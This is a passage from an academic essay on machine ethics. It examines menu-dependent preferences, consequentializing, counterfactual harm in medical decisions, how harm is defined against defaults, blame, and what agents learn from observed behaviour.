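In another of Sen's examples, an option you don't want again reverses your ranking of two others, but this time because you learn something about your host from the menu. A distant acquaintance invites you in for tea and you accept. If he had offered you a choice of tea or cocaine, you would have gone home. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, show that one fixed ranking can explain these choices. You like tea in a house without cocaine best, then going home, then tea in a house with cocaine, then the cocaine.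 When he offers only tea, you don't know which kind of house it is, and you accept despite the risk.

An observer could tell the two cases apart by experiment, but not from a record of the choices alone. Someone who already knows about the cocaine will stay at home even if the host mentions only tea, whereas a guest who knows everything about the apples will still leave the last one.

### Redescribing the options

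The natural reply to Sen is that "take an apple" covers two different options. One leaves an apple for somebody else and the other leaves an empty basket. Suppose that an apple is worth 3 to the guest and that emptying the basket costs her 5:

| Option | Reward |
|---|---|
| Take an apple and leave another | 3 |
| Take nothing | 0 |
| Take the only apple | −2 |

A single ranking now fits both choices. A Markov decision process can represent this ranking directly, because the reward R(s, a) can depend on the state, and the state includes the number of apples in the basket. Unlike the waiter, who needed a record of the past, the guest only has to look in the basket. The example therefore rules out rewards that attach to acts regardless of the alternatives, but not Markov rewards in general.

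Sometimes the description must include more than the contents of the basket. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) points out that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. A guest who would never take the last apple may be delighted if her host puts it on her plate. Whether she takes it or is given it, she gets the apple and the basket ends up empty, so the description also has to record who decided.

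Bossert and Suzumura leave the options as they are and add the norm separately. In their model, a norm is a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that people may not choose from it. The guest's norm needs only one pair, which forbids the apple when the menu is one apple or nothing. She takes the option she likes best among those that remain, and the ranking "apple above nothing" fits both her choices. This resembles the hybrid of norms and reward that Arnold and colleagues recommend. It also represents her wish for the apple separately from the rule against taking it, whereas the −2 combines them in one number.

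### Consequentializing

Moral philosophers make a version of this move. Consequentialism holds that an act is right if and only if its outcome is the best available. When a critic describes an act that has the best outcome but still seems wrong, the consequentialist can reply that the wrongness is part of the outcome and makes it worse. Philosophers call this consequentializing. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes James Dreier's recipe for doing so, which is to take whatever features of an action are relevant under a theory and build them into the consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. The penalties for broken promises in the previous section follow the same recipe.

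If the recipe worked for every moral theory, consequentialism would rule nothing out. Brown argues that it doesn't. He treats each outcome as a whole possible world, and asks for one ranking of worlds, the same for every person and every choice, that makes the right acts exactly those with the best outcomes. He proves that a moral theory has such a ranking if and only if it meets three conditions:

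- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same alternatives, the same ones are right for both.
- No moral dilemmas: in every situation, at least one alternative is right.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is never right in any situation where x is available.

The polite guest's choices are consistent with dominance in Brown's model, although they seem to violate it. When the basket holds one apple, taking it is wrong and taking nothing is right. When it holds two, she may take one, although she could still take nothing. Taking an apple empties the basket in the first case and leaves an apple in the second, so the resulting worlds are different outcomes in the model.

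A theory that accepts "good enough" does violate it. In Brown's example, an act is right if it produces at least 80 percent of the well-being of every alternative. Suppose the options produce 100, 80 and 120. The threshold is 96, so the option that produces 100 is right and the one that produces 80 is wrong. If an option that produces 60 replaces the one that produces 120, the threshold falls to 80 and the first two options are both right.

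Brown's limits don't all apply to machines. A robot's reward function belongs to that robot, so a designer can penalise it for breaking its own promises while ignoring everybody else's. Agent neutrality then fails, and the robot works perfectly well. (Philosophers also dispute this limit. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues, against Brown among others, that agent-neutral consequentialism is consistent with constraints on what each agent may do, provided that it assesses states in a first-personal way.)

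The limit on moral dilemmas does apply, because an agent that chooses among finitely many options by their scores always has a best one. Suppose the host will be hurt if the guest refuses the last apple, and the other guests will be offended if she accepts it. An agent following a reward function chooses the lesser offence, which is right on Brown's definition. Anyone who thinks she does wrong either way needs something besides the ranking to represent this. The monitors that Neufeld and colleagues attach to each norm could represent it, since they would register a breach whichever option she chose.

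Brown asks only that the verdicts match. His version of consequentialism doesn't claim that acts are right because their outcomes are best, and he lets the defender define "the good" as whatever ought to be maximised. Likewise, a designer may assign a reward of −5 to emptying the basket because that number gives the right verdict. But then the number cannot also explain the verdict, and a guest who asks why emptying the basket is bad will learn only that the designer didn't want the robot to do it.

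### A separate reward for every menu

Redescription can also make it too easy to find a reward function that fits. If an apple from a basket of one and an apple from a basket of two are different options, then any option becomes a different option when the menu changes. An observer can then give a reward of 1 to whatever a person chose from each menu and 0 to everything else on it. This method fits the polite guest, a rude guest, and somebody who chooses by rolling dice.

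Three options give four menus with a real choice (three pairs and the full set), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns of choice. A single ranking without ties allows only six of them, whereas separate rewards for each menu allow all 24.

If each menu can have its own reward, the theory allows any pattern of choices and so predicts nothing. Ten options, for example, form 1,013 menus of two or more. If a person chooses by a single ranking, their choices from the 45 pairs determine what they will choose from the other 968 menus. If each menu has its own reward, an observer who has seen their choices from 1,012 menus still has no basis for predicting their choice from the last one.

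Bossert and Suzumura's list of forbidden pairs has the same weakness if the observer fills it in afterwards. They don't restrict how the norms come about, so an observer could declare that a norm forbade everything the person didn't choose, and any behaviour would pass as rational. Their theorems avoid this by starting from a known norm. We can use the theorems to test whether someone's choices make sense under that norm, but not to discover the norm.

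Brown has a related objection to making an outcome's goodness depend on the menu. If it does, comparisons between outcomes on different menus never affect what anyone should choose, so you could raise or lower all the outcomes on one menu together without changing any verdict. Many rankings would then fit the same verdicts equally well, and none would be the one true ranking that consequentialism needs. In reward learning, many reward functions already fit the same behaviour, and menu-relative rewards make this problem worse.

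Menu dependence isn't empty in itself, however. The 80 percent rule depends on the menu and still gives a verdict on menus that nobody has seen before. The constraint that redescription needs is a fixed rule, stated in terms that carry over from one menu to the next. Several rules of this kind fit the guest's two choices. Here the number of people includes the guest herself:

| Rule | 1 apple, 2 people | 2 apples, 2 people | 2 apples, 4 people |
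|---|---|---|---|
| Leave something in the basket | Leave it | Take one | Take one |
| Leave one for each other person | Leave it | Take one | Leave them |
| Separate reward for each menu | Leave it | Take one | No prediction |

Watching a larger party would show which of the two rules she follows, but someone must first decide which differences between menus may count. The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. By this test, it matters whether the basket is left empty but not what colour it is. The proposal is sensible, but it requires judging what counts as a good reason before interpreting behaviour, as Sen said an observer must.

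A learning program could instead look for a few features that predict choices across many menus. It might well find "number of apples left" without help. It would also find "red basket" if the host happened to use the red one whenever fruit was short.

### A guest who dislikes apples

Suppose a man at the same table also leaves the last apple, but only because he can't stand apples. A film of the dinner would show him and the polite guest doing the same thing. She deserves a little credit for her consideration, while he deserves none, though he has done nothing wrong.

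In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik treat this kind of difference as a matter of what philosophers call fittingness, which concerns how well an agent responds to a situation. In their example, someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds well to the situation, while someone who donates the same amount because most doctors have brown eyes does not.

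*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) applies its ethical tests to action plans of the form "if the facts are such-and-such, then do A", which offers a way to make the difference more precise. The polite guest's plan is roughly "if this is the last one and others may want it, leave it", and the man's is "if it's an apple, leave it". Leaving the apple carries out both plans. A stationary policy is also a list of if-then instructions, but each "if" is the whole state, including the wallpaper, so the policy doesn't show which part of the state the agent was responding to.

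Changing the situation does show it, at least partly:

| Guest | One apple | Two apples |
|---|---|---|
| Likes apples, polite | Leaves it | Takes one |
| Likes apples, rude | Takes it | Takes one |
| Dislikes apples, polite | Leaves it | Leaves both |
| Dislikes apples, rude | Leaves it | Leaves both |

If a guest leaves the last apple but takes one when there are two, an observer can infer that the guest likes apples and that something about emptying the basket outweighs this. Inverse reinforcement learning can infer the same thing if the state includes the number of apples. Behaviour across several situations reveals dispositions, which weakens the objection that the method uses only behaviour. But changing the number of apples won't distinguish a polite guest who dislikes apples from a rude guest who dislikes them, because neither will take one. The observer would have to see what each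 does with the last piece of a fruit they both want, such as a plum.

The test with plums can't distinguish every motive either. A guest who likes fruit but leaves the last piece only because she hopes to be invited again will pass every test so far. She might behave differently if she were alone with the basket, or at the house of someone she will never see again. An observer who can't arrange such situations may have to ask her why she left the fruit, and then judge whether her answer is honest.

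### Right and wrong, good and bad

Knoks and Slavkovik list five ways, taken from the philosopher Selim Berker, in which right and wrong differ from good and bad. For example, goodness comes in degrees and rightness doesn't, and an act can be neither good nor bad but must be either right or wrong. In their table, good and bad also depend on the alternatives while right and wrong don't, but these two entries seem to be swapped. When Knoks and Slavkovik apply these words to reinforcement learning, they call an action good if its reward is positive and right if it belongs to the optimal policy. Adding a better action changes the optimal policy but not the old action's reward.

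The ordinary meanings of the words also suggest that the entries should be swapped. Suppose two children are drowning and a swimmer rescues one of them. It is good that the child is alive, whatever else the swimmer could have done. But whether she acted rightly depends on whether she could also have reached the other child without much danger. To call an act right is to say that the agent may choose it over everything else available, so the judgment depends on the alternatives. The contrast holds only for plain "good" and "bad", since "better" and "best" also require a comparison.

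Reward maximisation already judges an act partly by its alternatives. Each act has its own reward, but whether it is optimal depends on the other acts available. When the second child comes within reach, rescuing only one child stops being optimal, though its reward hasn't changed. The last apple example needs a stronger dependence, in which the alternatives change how two options rank against each other. Taking nothing is better than taking the only apple, but the presence of a second apple makes taking the first better than taking nothing, although the second is no better than the first and the guest doesn't have to touch it. No fixed pair of rewards for "apple" and "nothing" can reproduce this reversal.

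### Blame without alternatives

Arnold and colleagues extend their claim about alternatives from right and wrong to responsibility. They write that counterfactuals are how one enters into "social appraisals of blame and praise". The best-known objection to this is in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969).

In a dinner-table version of his argument, a greedy guest takes the last apple. Without the guest's knowledge, a prankster has a device that can control his brain, and will use it to make him take the apple if he shows any sign of holding back. He shows none, so the prankster does nothing. The guest could not have left the apple, but he seems just as blameworthy as he would be without the prankster.

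One reply is that the guest did have an alternative, since he could have begun to hold back. John Martin Fischer calls such an alternative a "flicker of freedom" and thinks it too slight to make anybody responsible. Another reply is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If the guest couldn't leave the apple, it wasn't wrong to take it, and he can't be blameworthy for an act that wasn't wrong. Blame would then depend on alternatives because wrongness does. Philosophers still disagree about which side is correct.

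If Frankfurt is right, blame depends on why the guest actually took the apple. Likewise, a customer in the café queue who waits out of courtesy and never notices the steel barrier deserves as much credit as anyone else, even though she couldn't have pushed in. Counterfactuals are then evidence about reasons, but they can mislead. With the prankster in the room, a polite guest would also have ended up taking the apple, so the counterfactual doesn't distinguish the two guests.

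Arnold and colleagues' claim therefore needs narrowing, but much of it still holds, because they ask why the agent chose as it did as well as what else it could have done. Knoks and Slavkovik treat blameworthiness as a separate category and consider it less directly relevant to machine ethics. What a serving robot would do with two apples matters even if nobody blames the robot, because someone has to decide whether to let it serve fruit again.

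### Asking "why not the other option?"

An agent might tell people why it left the apple. Knoks and Slavkovik complain that agents trained on human feedback can offer no real justification beyond "it maximized the reward". They draw on a list of three uses for reasons: explaining why someone ought to act, justifying the act, and guiding other people. A robot that reports a score of −2 for taking the last apple does none of these very well.

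Part of the trouble is that a standard reward function gives each action a single number. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that smoking a cigarette is good in one respect (pleasure) and bad in another (health), and a single total hides both. They suggest at least adding a separate reward function for morality, though this still allows only one kind of moral reason. If a designer stores 3 for the apple and −5 for emptying the basket under separate labels, the robot can report that the apple counted in favour and the empty basket counted against. But a neural network that has learned only the total has no such labels.

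In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) help people understand such a network by comparing paths. Their program takes part of a path that the agent followed and constructs another that starts in the same state but continues with different actions. It shows both paths with the average reward of each. In their illustration, a car that drives straight gets +4, and one that swerves gets +2. A user can guess from this that the learned reward penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane. Among other criteria, the program looks for pairs of short, similar paths with clearly different rewards.

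They tested the method in a simulated burning building where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. The program learned a reward function from 1,000 demonstrations and then produced comparisons to explain it. A second neural network, standing in for a human user, learned from these comparisons to predict the reward the function would give to paths the network had not seen. The comparisons made its predictions more accurate, though not perfect. It is unclear whether they would help a person as much, because people don't learn from a thousand examples the way a network does.

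At the dinner table, such a comparison would show that leaving the last apple scores 0 and taking it scores less, both for the polite guest and for the man who dislikes apples. Both paths in a comparison start in the same state, so the number of apples stays fixed, but an observer has to change that number to tell the two guests apart. The program favours variety, so a user may also see a comparison that starts with two apples, and can then work out the difference. But as with the penalty for pushing in, a user can't tell from the scores what the −5 stands for.

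Explicit norms allow a different kind of answer. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), by Kasenberg and colleagues, describes an agent that satisfies a set of rules written in temporal logic as far as it can. A user can ask what it did, which rules it has and how far it broke them. If the user asks why it didn't do something else, the agent compares what happened with a course of events in which it did that, checking both against its rules. A serving robot of this kind could answer, "If I had taken the apple, I would have broken the rule against emptying the basket."

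This separates the two guests without a second apple. If a robot left the apple for some other reason, the answer would be that no rule required it to, or that its rule was about something else. The answer is also evidence about what caused the behaviour, provided the agent uses the rules it cites when it chooses. If the rules come from norm inference, the one it cites may be only a preference, like the "norms" from the grid worlds.

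The robot still couldn't say why the rule deserves to be followed. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish the question of why an act is right overall from that of why a fact counts as a reason for it. You can answer the first question by citing the reason, which here is that somebody else might want the apple. To explain why other people's wants count at all, you need a moral theory, such as one about consequences or respect. A robot can manage most dinners without such a theory, but it needs one if another guest challenges the rule itself.

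### The letter and the spirit

A robot can cite a rule correctly and still misunderstand it. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that a norm has a spirit that rigid interpretation often misses, and that reinforcement learning and similar data-driven methods cannot adequately capture it when robots interact with people in real time.

Suppose the robot's rule is never to empty the basket. It could cut the last apple in half, take one half, and keep taking half of what remains until only a sliver is left, without ever breaking the rule. It would also leave the last apple to rot after everybody else had gone home. A reward of −5 for emptying the basket leads to the same absurd results, because it describes the act in the same way.

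The problem therefore affects explicit norms as well as rewards, and Arnold and Scheutz want norm learning to combine common-sense inference with learning from data rather than rely on written rules alone. As with the consent formula, someone who sees the robot slicing the apple can at least find and correct the faulty words in a stored rule. A defender of reward learning can reply that the spirit of a norm is its purpose, and that a purpose is what a reward function represents best. Instead of penalising the empty basket, the designer could reward the robot for making sure that the other guests get the fruit they want. This robot would have no reason to cut slivers, and it would finish the fruit once everyone had left.

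But it wouldn't quite follow the norm either. Suppose two polite people who both like apples are sitting in front of two apples. Whoever reaches out first gets one, and the other person then has to leave the last one. If the norm's purpose were to make sure that the other person gets an apple, taking the first one would defeat it just as taking the last would. Perhaps the purpose is to show consideration, even though this leaves an apple uneaten.

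A host often ends the stand-off by handing the last apple to somebody, and everyone at the table understands that this person may now eat it. Sen's point about who does the choosing applies here too. A robot that had learned only to avoid the last apple would refuse it, and would probably seem rude.

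## Two treatments with the same recovery rate

The dinner guest could count the apples in the basket. A doctor cannot see how a patient would have fared under another treatment, yet people judge doctors partly by this. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a disease from which half of all patients recover without treatment. Drug A cures 60 percent of the patients who take it and has no effect on the other 40 percent, half of whom recover anyway. Drug B cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. The recovery rates are

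A: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

B: 0.8

A reward of 1 for each recovery and 0 for each death cannot distinguish the two drugs. Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically favour A. They cite no survey, but the preference fits the maxim "first, do no harm". Everyone who dies after taking A would have died without it, whereas B kills some people who would have recovered on their own.

### Harm as a shortfall

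Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, which here is to give no treatment. If the patient would have been better off under the default, the harm is the size of the difference, and otherwise it is zero:

harm = max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

Benefit is the same difference the other way round. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account of harm.

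Calculating it requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one variable's value from its direct causes and from unobserved background factors. To find out what would have happened to a particular patient, you keep her background factors the same, change the treatment, and recalculate the outcome.

For the two drugs, Richens and colleagues use three background factors. Half of the patients are robust enough to survive the disease, 40 percent are resistant to A, and 20 percent are allergic to B. The three factors are independent of each other. The equations are:

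- without treatment, a patient recovers if she is robust;
- with A, she recovers if she is robust or not resistant;
- with B, she recovers if she is not allergic.

A patient who dies after taking A cannot be robust, so she would have died anyway, and A's expected harm is zero. For B, 100 typical patients divide up like this:

| Patients | Number | Untreated | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, not allergic | 40 | Recover | Recover |
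| Robust, allergic | 10 | Recover | Die |
| Not robust, not allergic | 40 | Die | Recover |
| Not robust, allergic | 10 | Die | Die |

Of every 100 patients, treatment A saves 30 and harms none, while treatment B saves 40 and harms ten, an expected harm of 0.10. With either treatment, 30 more patients recover than without treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept one more harmed patient in exchange for one more saved.

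The same model gives the harm in a single case. If a patient took B and died, she must have been allergic. Her death is not evidence of whether she was robust, so there is a 50% chance that she would have lived without the drug, and the harm is 0.5.

### What recovery rates leave open

The figure of 0.10 depends on the assumption that the allergy is independent of robustness. Without that assumption, let h be the share of patients who would recover untreated but die under B. The recovery rates fix the totals in this table, and h then determines the other entries:

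| | Recovers under B | Dies under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would recover untreated | 0.5 − h | h | 0.5 |
| Would die untreated | 0.3 + h | 0.2 − h | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

No share of patients can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.2. If h is 0, B kills only people whom the disease would have killed, and if h is 0.2, everyone B kills would have lived without it. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because it would only measure the totals more precisely. No patient can both take the drug and go without it. An autopsy might show that an allergic reaction killed someone, but not whether she would have survived the disease.

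The table for A has the same totals, so its harm could also be anything from 0 to 0.2. A trial that recorded only recoveries and deaths could not distinguish the drugs. A's harm is zero because we assume in this example that it has no effect on the patients it doesn't cure, which is a claim about how the drug works.

Other information about the patients can narrow the range of possible harm rates. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits Gadbury and colleagues with first deriving the tightest bounds for the simple case, in 2004, and studies the bounds obtained by dividing patients into groups by characteristics measured before treatment. Suppose a blood test splits the patients into two equal groups. In the first, 90 percent recover untreated and 5 percent die under B. In the second, 10 percent recover untreated and 35 percent die under B. The overall rates are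 the same as before, but B can now harm at most 5 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, or 7.5 percent of all patients, which rules out an overall harm rate of 10 percent. A test that perfectly predicted who would recover untreated would determine the harm rate exactly. Real tests are imperfect, and Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, expect them to help less when there are more than two possible outcomes.

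### Putting harm into the reward

To make an agent averse to harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a multiple of the harm from the utility:

V = U − λ × harm

The number λ sets how much extra weight harm receives. If λ is 1, A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.7.

Once someone has supplied a causal model and a default, an ordinary reward can penalise harm. The designer gives 1 for a recovery, 0 for a death after A, and −0.5λ for a death after B, since half of the deaths after B are harms. Richens and colleagues extend the method to decisions over time, where the penalised reward is still Markov. So a defender of reward learning can fairly claim that a reward function can express "do no harm".

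However, as with the robot that must always be able to return, these reward values are correct only in one known world. If the manufacturer changed B so that only patients too weak to survive the disease reacted to it, and B still killed 20 percent, the correct value for a death after B would be 0. If only robust patients reacted, it would be −λ. The recovery rate is 80 percent in every case, so the designer could not tell from it that the reward had become wrong.

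Watching doctors doesn't solve this, because their choices don't show why they prefer A. A machine that learned only to avoid B would keep avoiding it even after the manufacturer had fixed the problem doctors were concerned about.

A theorem in *Counterfactual harm* generalises the point to objectives that score only the context, the action and the actual outcome, including expected utility and the usual sum of discounted rewards. An action is strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The theorem assumes that the agent has at least two actions besides the default, and that the best outcome of any of these actions is better than the worst outcome of any other. Then, for any objective of this kind, some change in how actions produce outcomes makes a strictly harmful action best or tied for best.

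Suppose the two drugs have the same recovery rates in two possible worlds. In the first, A harms 20 percent of patients and B harms nobody. In the second, B harms 20 percent and A harms nobody. An objective based on actual outcomes gives each drug the same score in both worlds. An objective that favours A is therefore wrong in the first world, one that favours B is wrong in the second, and one that is indifferent permits the harmful choice in both.

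Taken literally, the theorem has an exception. An objective that gives 1 for leaving the patient untreated and 0 for anything else never leads to harm by this definition, because the default cannot be worse than itself. The proof avoids this exception by restricting the agent's options. The exception has no practical use, since an agent with this objective would never treat anyone. Any objective that leads an agent to prescribe one of the drugs can still make it prescribe the more harmful one.

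The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely, that the resulting harm would be large, or that an agent with the harm penalty would do better in practice. Richens and colleagues prove that the penalised objective never favours a strictly harmful action, but they assume that the agent knows the true causal model, even after the world has changed. In the two worlds above, the agent could not learn from recoveries which drug was harmful. Someone would have to tell it, and a designer given the same information could rewrite the reward instead.

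Richens and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and suggest using the upper bound on harm if the model is unknown. But this bound is 0.2 for both A and B, so the agent is again indifferent between them. The bound also makes the agent very cautious. Each drug is now worth 0.8 − 0.2λ, so when λ is above 1.5 the agent prefers to leave everyone untreated, although 30 more patients in 100 would die.

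### Less risk and lower doses

Aversion to harm differs from ordinary caution. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80, and her return has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she earns, or cancel the investment and return the $80.

An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20. One that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, however strong the penalty, because it always prefers to resize the investment or cancel it. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the clever trade if λ is at least about 12. With a smaller λ, it also multiplies the investment by 20, so a mild aversion to harm would give Alice little protection.

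They then applied the method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model that other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose, and the default is a dose of zero. Average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg. With λ at 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. A dose with 0.2 percent less average improvement halves the expected harm, and one with 2 percent less reduces it by 90 percent.

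These percentages make the harm seem larger than it is. With the parameters Richens and colleagues report, their formula gives an average improvement of about 10.4 points on a standard symptom scale at 19.3 mg, and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Fewer than one patient in 200 would do worse on the drug than without it. Lowering the dose may still be sensible, since patients would lose so little by it, but the experiment hardly supports their conclusion that ignoring harm will often lead to "extreme harm values".

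The result also depends on an assumption that no trial can test. The model assumes that part of the random variation is the same for a patient with and without the drug, so it cancels out of the difference between the two outcomes. If that part were independent in the two cases, many more patients would do worse on the drug than without it, even though the distribution of outcomes at each dose would be unchanged.

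### Patients who would have died anyway

Ten of the 100 patients who take B are allergic and not robust. The drug kills them, but comparing their outcome with no treatment shows no harm, because the disease would have killed them too. This is a case of pre-emption, in which one cause produces an outcome before another can. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) repeats an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, yet the heart attack surely harmed him. Bradley thought this problem so serious that he proposed replacing the notion of harm.

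Beckers and colleagues think a better definition of causation solves it. They ask what would have happened without the heart attack, but allow some other facts to stay as they were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

Under their definition, an event harms a person if it leaves them below a default level of utility and causes this outcome rather than a better one that some alternative would have caused. Their paper *Quantifying Harm* (2022) applies this definition to the two drugs, with recovery as the default. B causes all 20 deaths among its patients. Of the 20 patients who die after taking A, 16 would have recovered with B, so A harms those 16. The other four would have died whatever the doctor did.

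A therefore harms 16 patients in 100 and B harms 20, compared with zero and ten on the original definition. Richens and colleagues object that people in medicine don't normally describe drugs this way. If A fails to save someone whom B would have saved, people call A less effective, and call it harmful only if the patient would have done better without it. This seems right about A, but Beckers and colleagues seem right about B, since a coroner would blame the drug for all 20 deaths.

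Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption with their own measure, path-specific harm, which counts only the effects that run along chosen causal paths. If we count death from the drug itself and hold fixed whether the disease killed the patient, B harms 20 patients and A harms none. This probably matches the doctors' preference best. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) shows that trials cannot determine these figures exactly either, and derives the tightest ranges the trials allow.

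Beckers and colleagues object that being able to choose the paths gives someone a lot of freedom to get the answer they want. Richens and colleagues reply that this freedom is necessary because two cases can have the same causal structure and still require different verdicts. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from stealing $2. In the other, someone shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. Most people would say the thief harmed Bob, but many would not say the shooter did.

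They also give a case in which holding facts fixed gives the wrong result. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will fire if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. The first sharpshooter did not fire. If we hold that fixed and suppose that the officer attempts a rescue, the soldier lives, so the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* implies that the officer harmed him, even though no rescue could have succeeded.

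### Choosing the default

Bradley's other serious problem was how to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman considers giving Robin some golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been otherwise, but Batman hasn't harmed him. Both groups of researchers solve this by comparing what happens with a default. Nobody owes Robin golf clubs, so the default should be that he has none. If Robin had paid for the clubs in a shop and the clerk kept them, the default should be that he has them.

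For the two drugs, the default matters more than anything else in the calculation. Using the original definition and the three independent factors, the number of patients harmed in 100 is:

| Action | Default: no treatment | Default: A | Default: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Drug A | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Drug B | 10 | 16 | 0 |

In a hospital where B is the standard treatment, a doctor who switches to A harms 16 patients in 100, and one who continues with B harms nobody. The causal model is the same in all three columns.

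Beckers and colleagues consider no treatment a bad default because, with that default, a doctor who never treats anyone harms nobody and seems preferable to one who prescribes B. This is a good objection to minimising harm alone. It is weaker against subtracting harm from utility, where no treatment has a value of 0.5 and B has a value of 0.8 − 0.1λ, so B is better when λ is below 3.

Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline, like the control group in a trial, and that the person asking about harm has to choose it. The baseline should be treatment with A for a doctor who withholds A against clinical guidelines, and no treatment for a passer-by who does nothing and has no duty of care. These choices are sensible, but they depend on knowing what the doctor and the passer-by owe the patient.

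A default level of utility depends on norms in the same way. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. This harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips and almost always receive them, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. The two cases have the same causal structure, and the money can be worth the same to both waiters, but the local norm differs. A machine would therefore have to know the tipping norm before it could tell whether the customer had done harm, and could not derive that norm from a general aversion to harm.

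The list of alternatives can be just as contentious. In another of their examples, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. It steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer assumes that drivers need ten seconds to react, so it allows the car only two options, to hit the fence or do nothing. Doing nothing would have injured Bob more severely. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have avoided both collisions. Judged against the manufacturer's two options, the car harmed Bob but prevented a worse injury. If alerting him belongs on the list and he is right about his driving, preventing the worse injury does not excuse the harm.

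Changing the default from one decision to the next creates a further problem. Sawant and Stensrud invented three options for patients with latent tuberculosis:

- With no treatment, one in six dies within a year and the rest still have latent tuberculosis.
- Strong antibiotics cure half of the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with an extensively drug-resistant form.
- Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form.

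Strong antibiotics make at most half of the patients worse off than no treatment would. Weak antibiotics make at most half of them worse off than strong antibiotics would, but at least two thirds worse off than no treatment would. A hospital that adopts as its standard any new treatment that helps at least as many people as it harms could therefore end up worse than where it started, by its own measure.

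Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful only if its average utility is lower than that of the current standard. Trials can establish this once someone has chosen the utilities, and the definition never leads to a circular ranking. But A and B are equal under this definition, so it leaves out the distinction that the doctors cared about. Besides, the circle arises only if the default changes between comparisons. With one fixed default, the formula V = U − λ × harm gives every treatment a single expected value, so the ranking cannot be circular.

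### From harm to blame

A doctor can harm a patient without being to blame, for example by prescribing a drug when nobody could have detected the patient's allergy to it. Beckers and colleagues note that natural events cause harm too, and their 2026 revision of *Quantifying Harm* still leaves a theory combining harm and blame for future work. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, treat blameworthiness and intention separately, and say that what the psychologist Bernard Weiner calls blame roughly combines the two. A doctor who prescribes B hoping to inherit from the patient differs in intention from one who prescribes it carelessly, even if both expect one patient in five to die.

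One simple measure of blameworthiness is how much the agent believed another option would have lowered the chance of the bad outcome. A doctor who knows the recovery rates and leaves a patient untreated scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the death. One who prescribes B instead of A scores zero, because the chance of death is the same with either drug. This calculation needs only recovery rates, so it can't distinguish the drugs. As with the last apple, the score also depends on how the bad outcome is described. Prescribing B scores 0.2 if the outcome is "the drug kills the patient", and 0.1 if it is "the patient dies but would have lived untreated".

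Basing the measure on beliefs helps with the greedy guest and the hidden prankster. The guest thought he could leave the apple, so he is fully to blame for taking it, even though he had no real alternative. A machine can store the probabilities it used to make a choice, so investigators could check its beliefs more easily than a doctor's. They would still have to decide whether the machine should have ordered an allergy test first.

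## Watching shoppers: telling a norm from a habit

What a machine learns by observation depends on whom it observes. Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with a shopping agent that has 50 dollars and wants a trinket. The trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent. The agent can buy it, leave without it, or walk out without paying and risk being caught and given a penalty of 100. Each step in the shop also carries a penalty of 0.1, which is small enough to ignore.

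Buying is worth 60 − 30 = 30. If q is the chance that the shop catches a thief, stealing is worth 60 − 100q, which is more than buying when q is below 0.3. This assumes that a caught thief keeps the trinket. If the shop took it back, stealing would be worth 60 − 160q, which is more than buying only when q is below about 0.19. Either way, a reward-maximising agent steals in a shop that catches one thief in ten, and a machine that takes this agent as its model learns to steal.

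Arnold and colleagues admit this is a problem for all moral learning by observation, not just inverse reinforcement learning. They add that an opaque learned reward makes it hard to retrain the machine in other ways, such as by talking to it. But a program that looked for explicit norms would do no better with these demonstrators, because the rule that best fits their behaviour is to take the trinket and leave.

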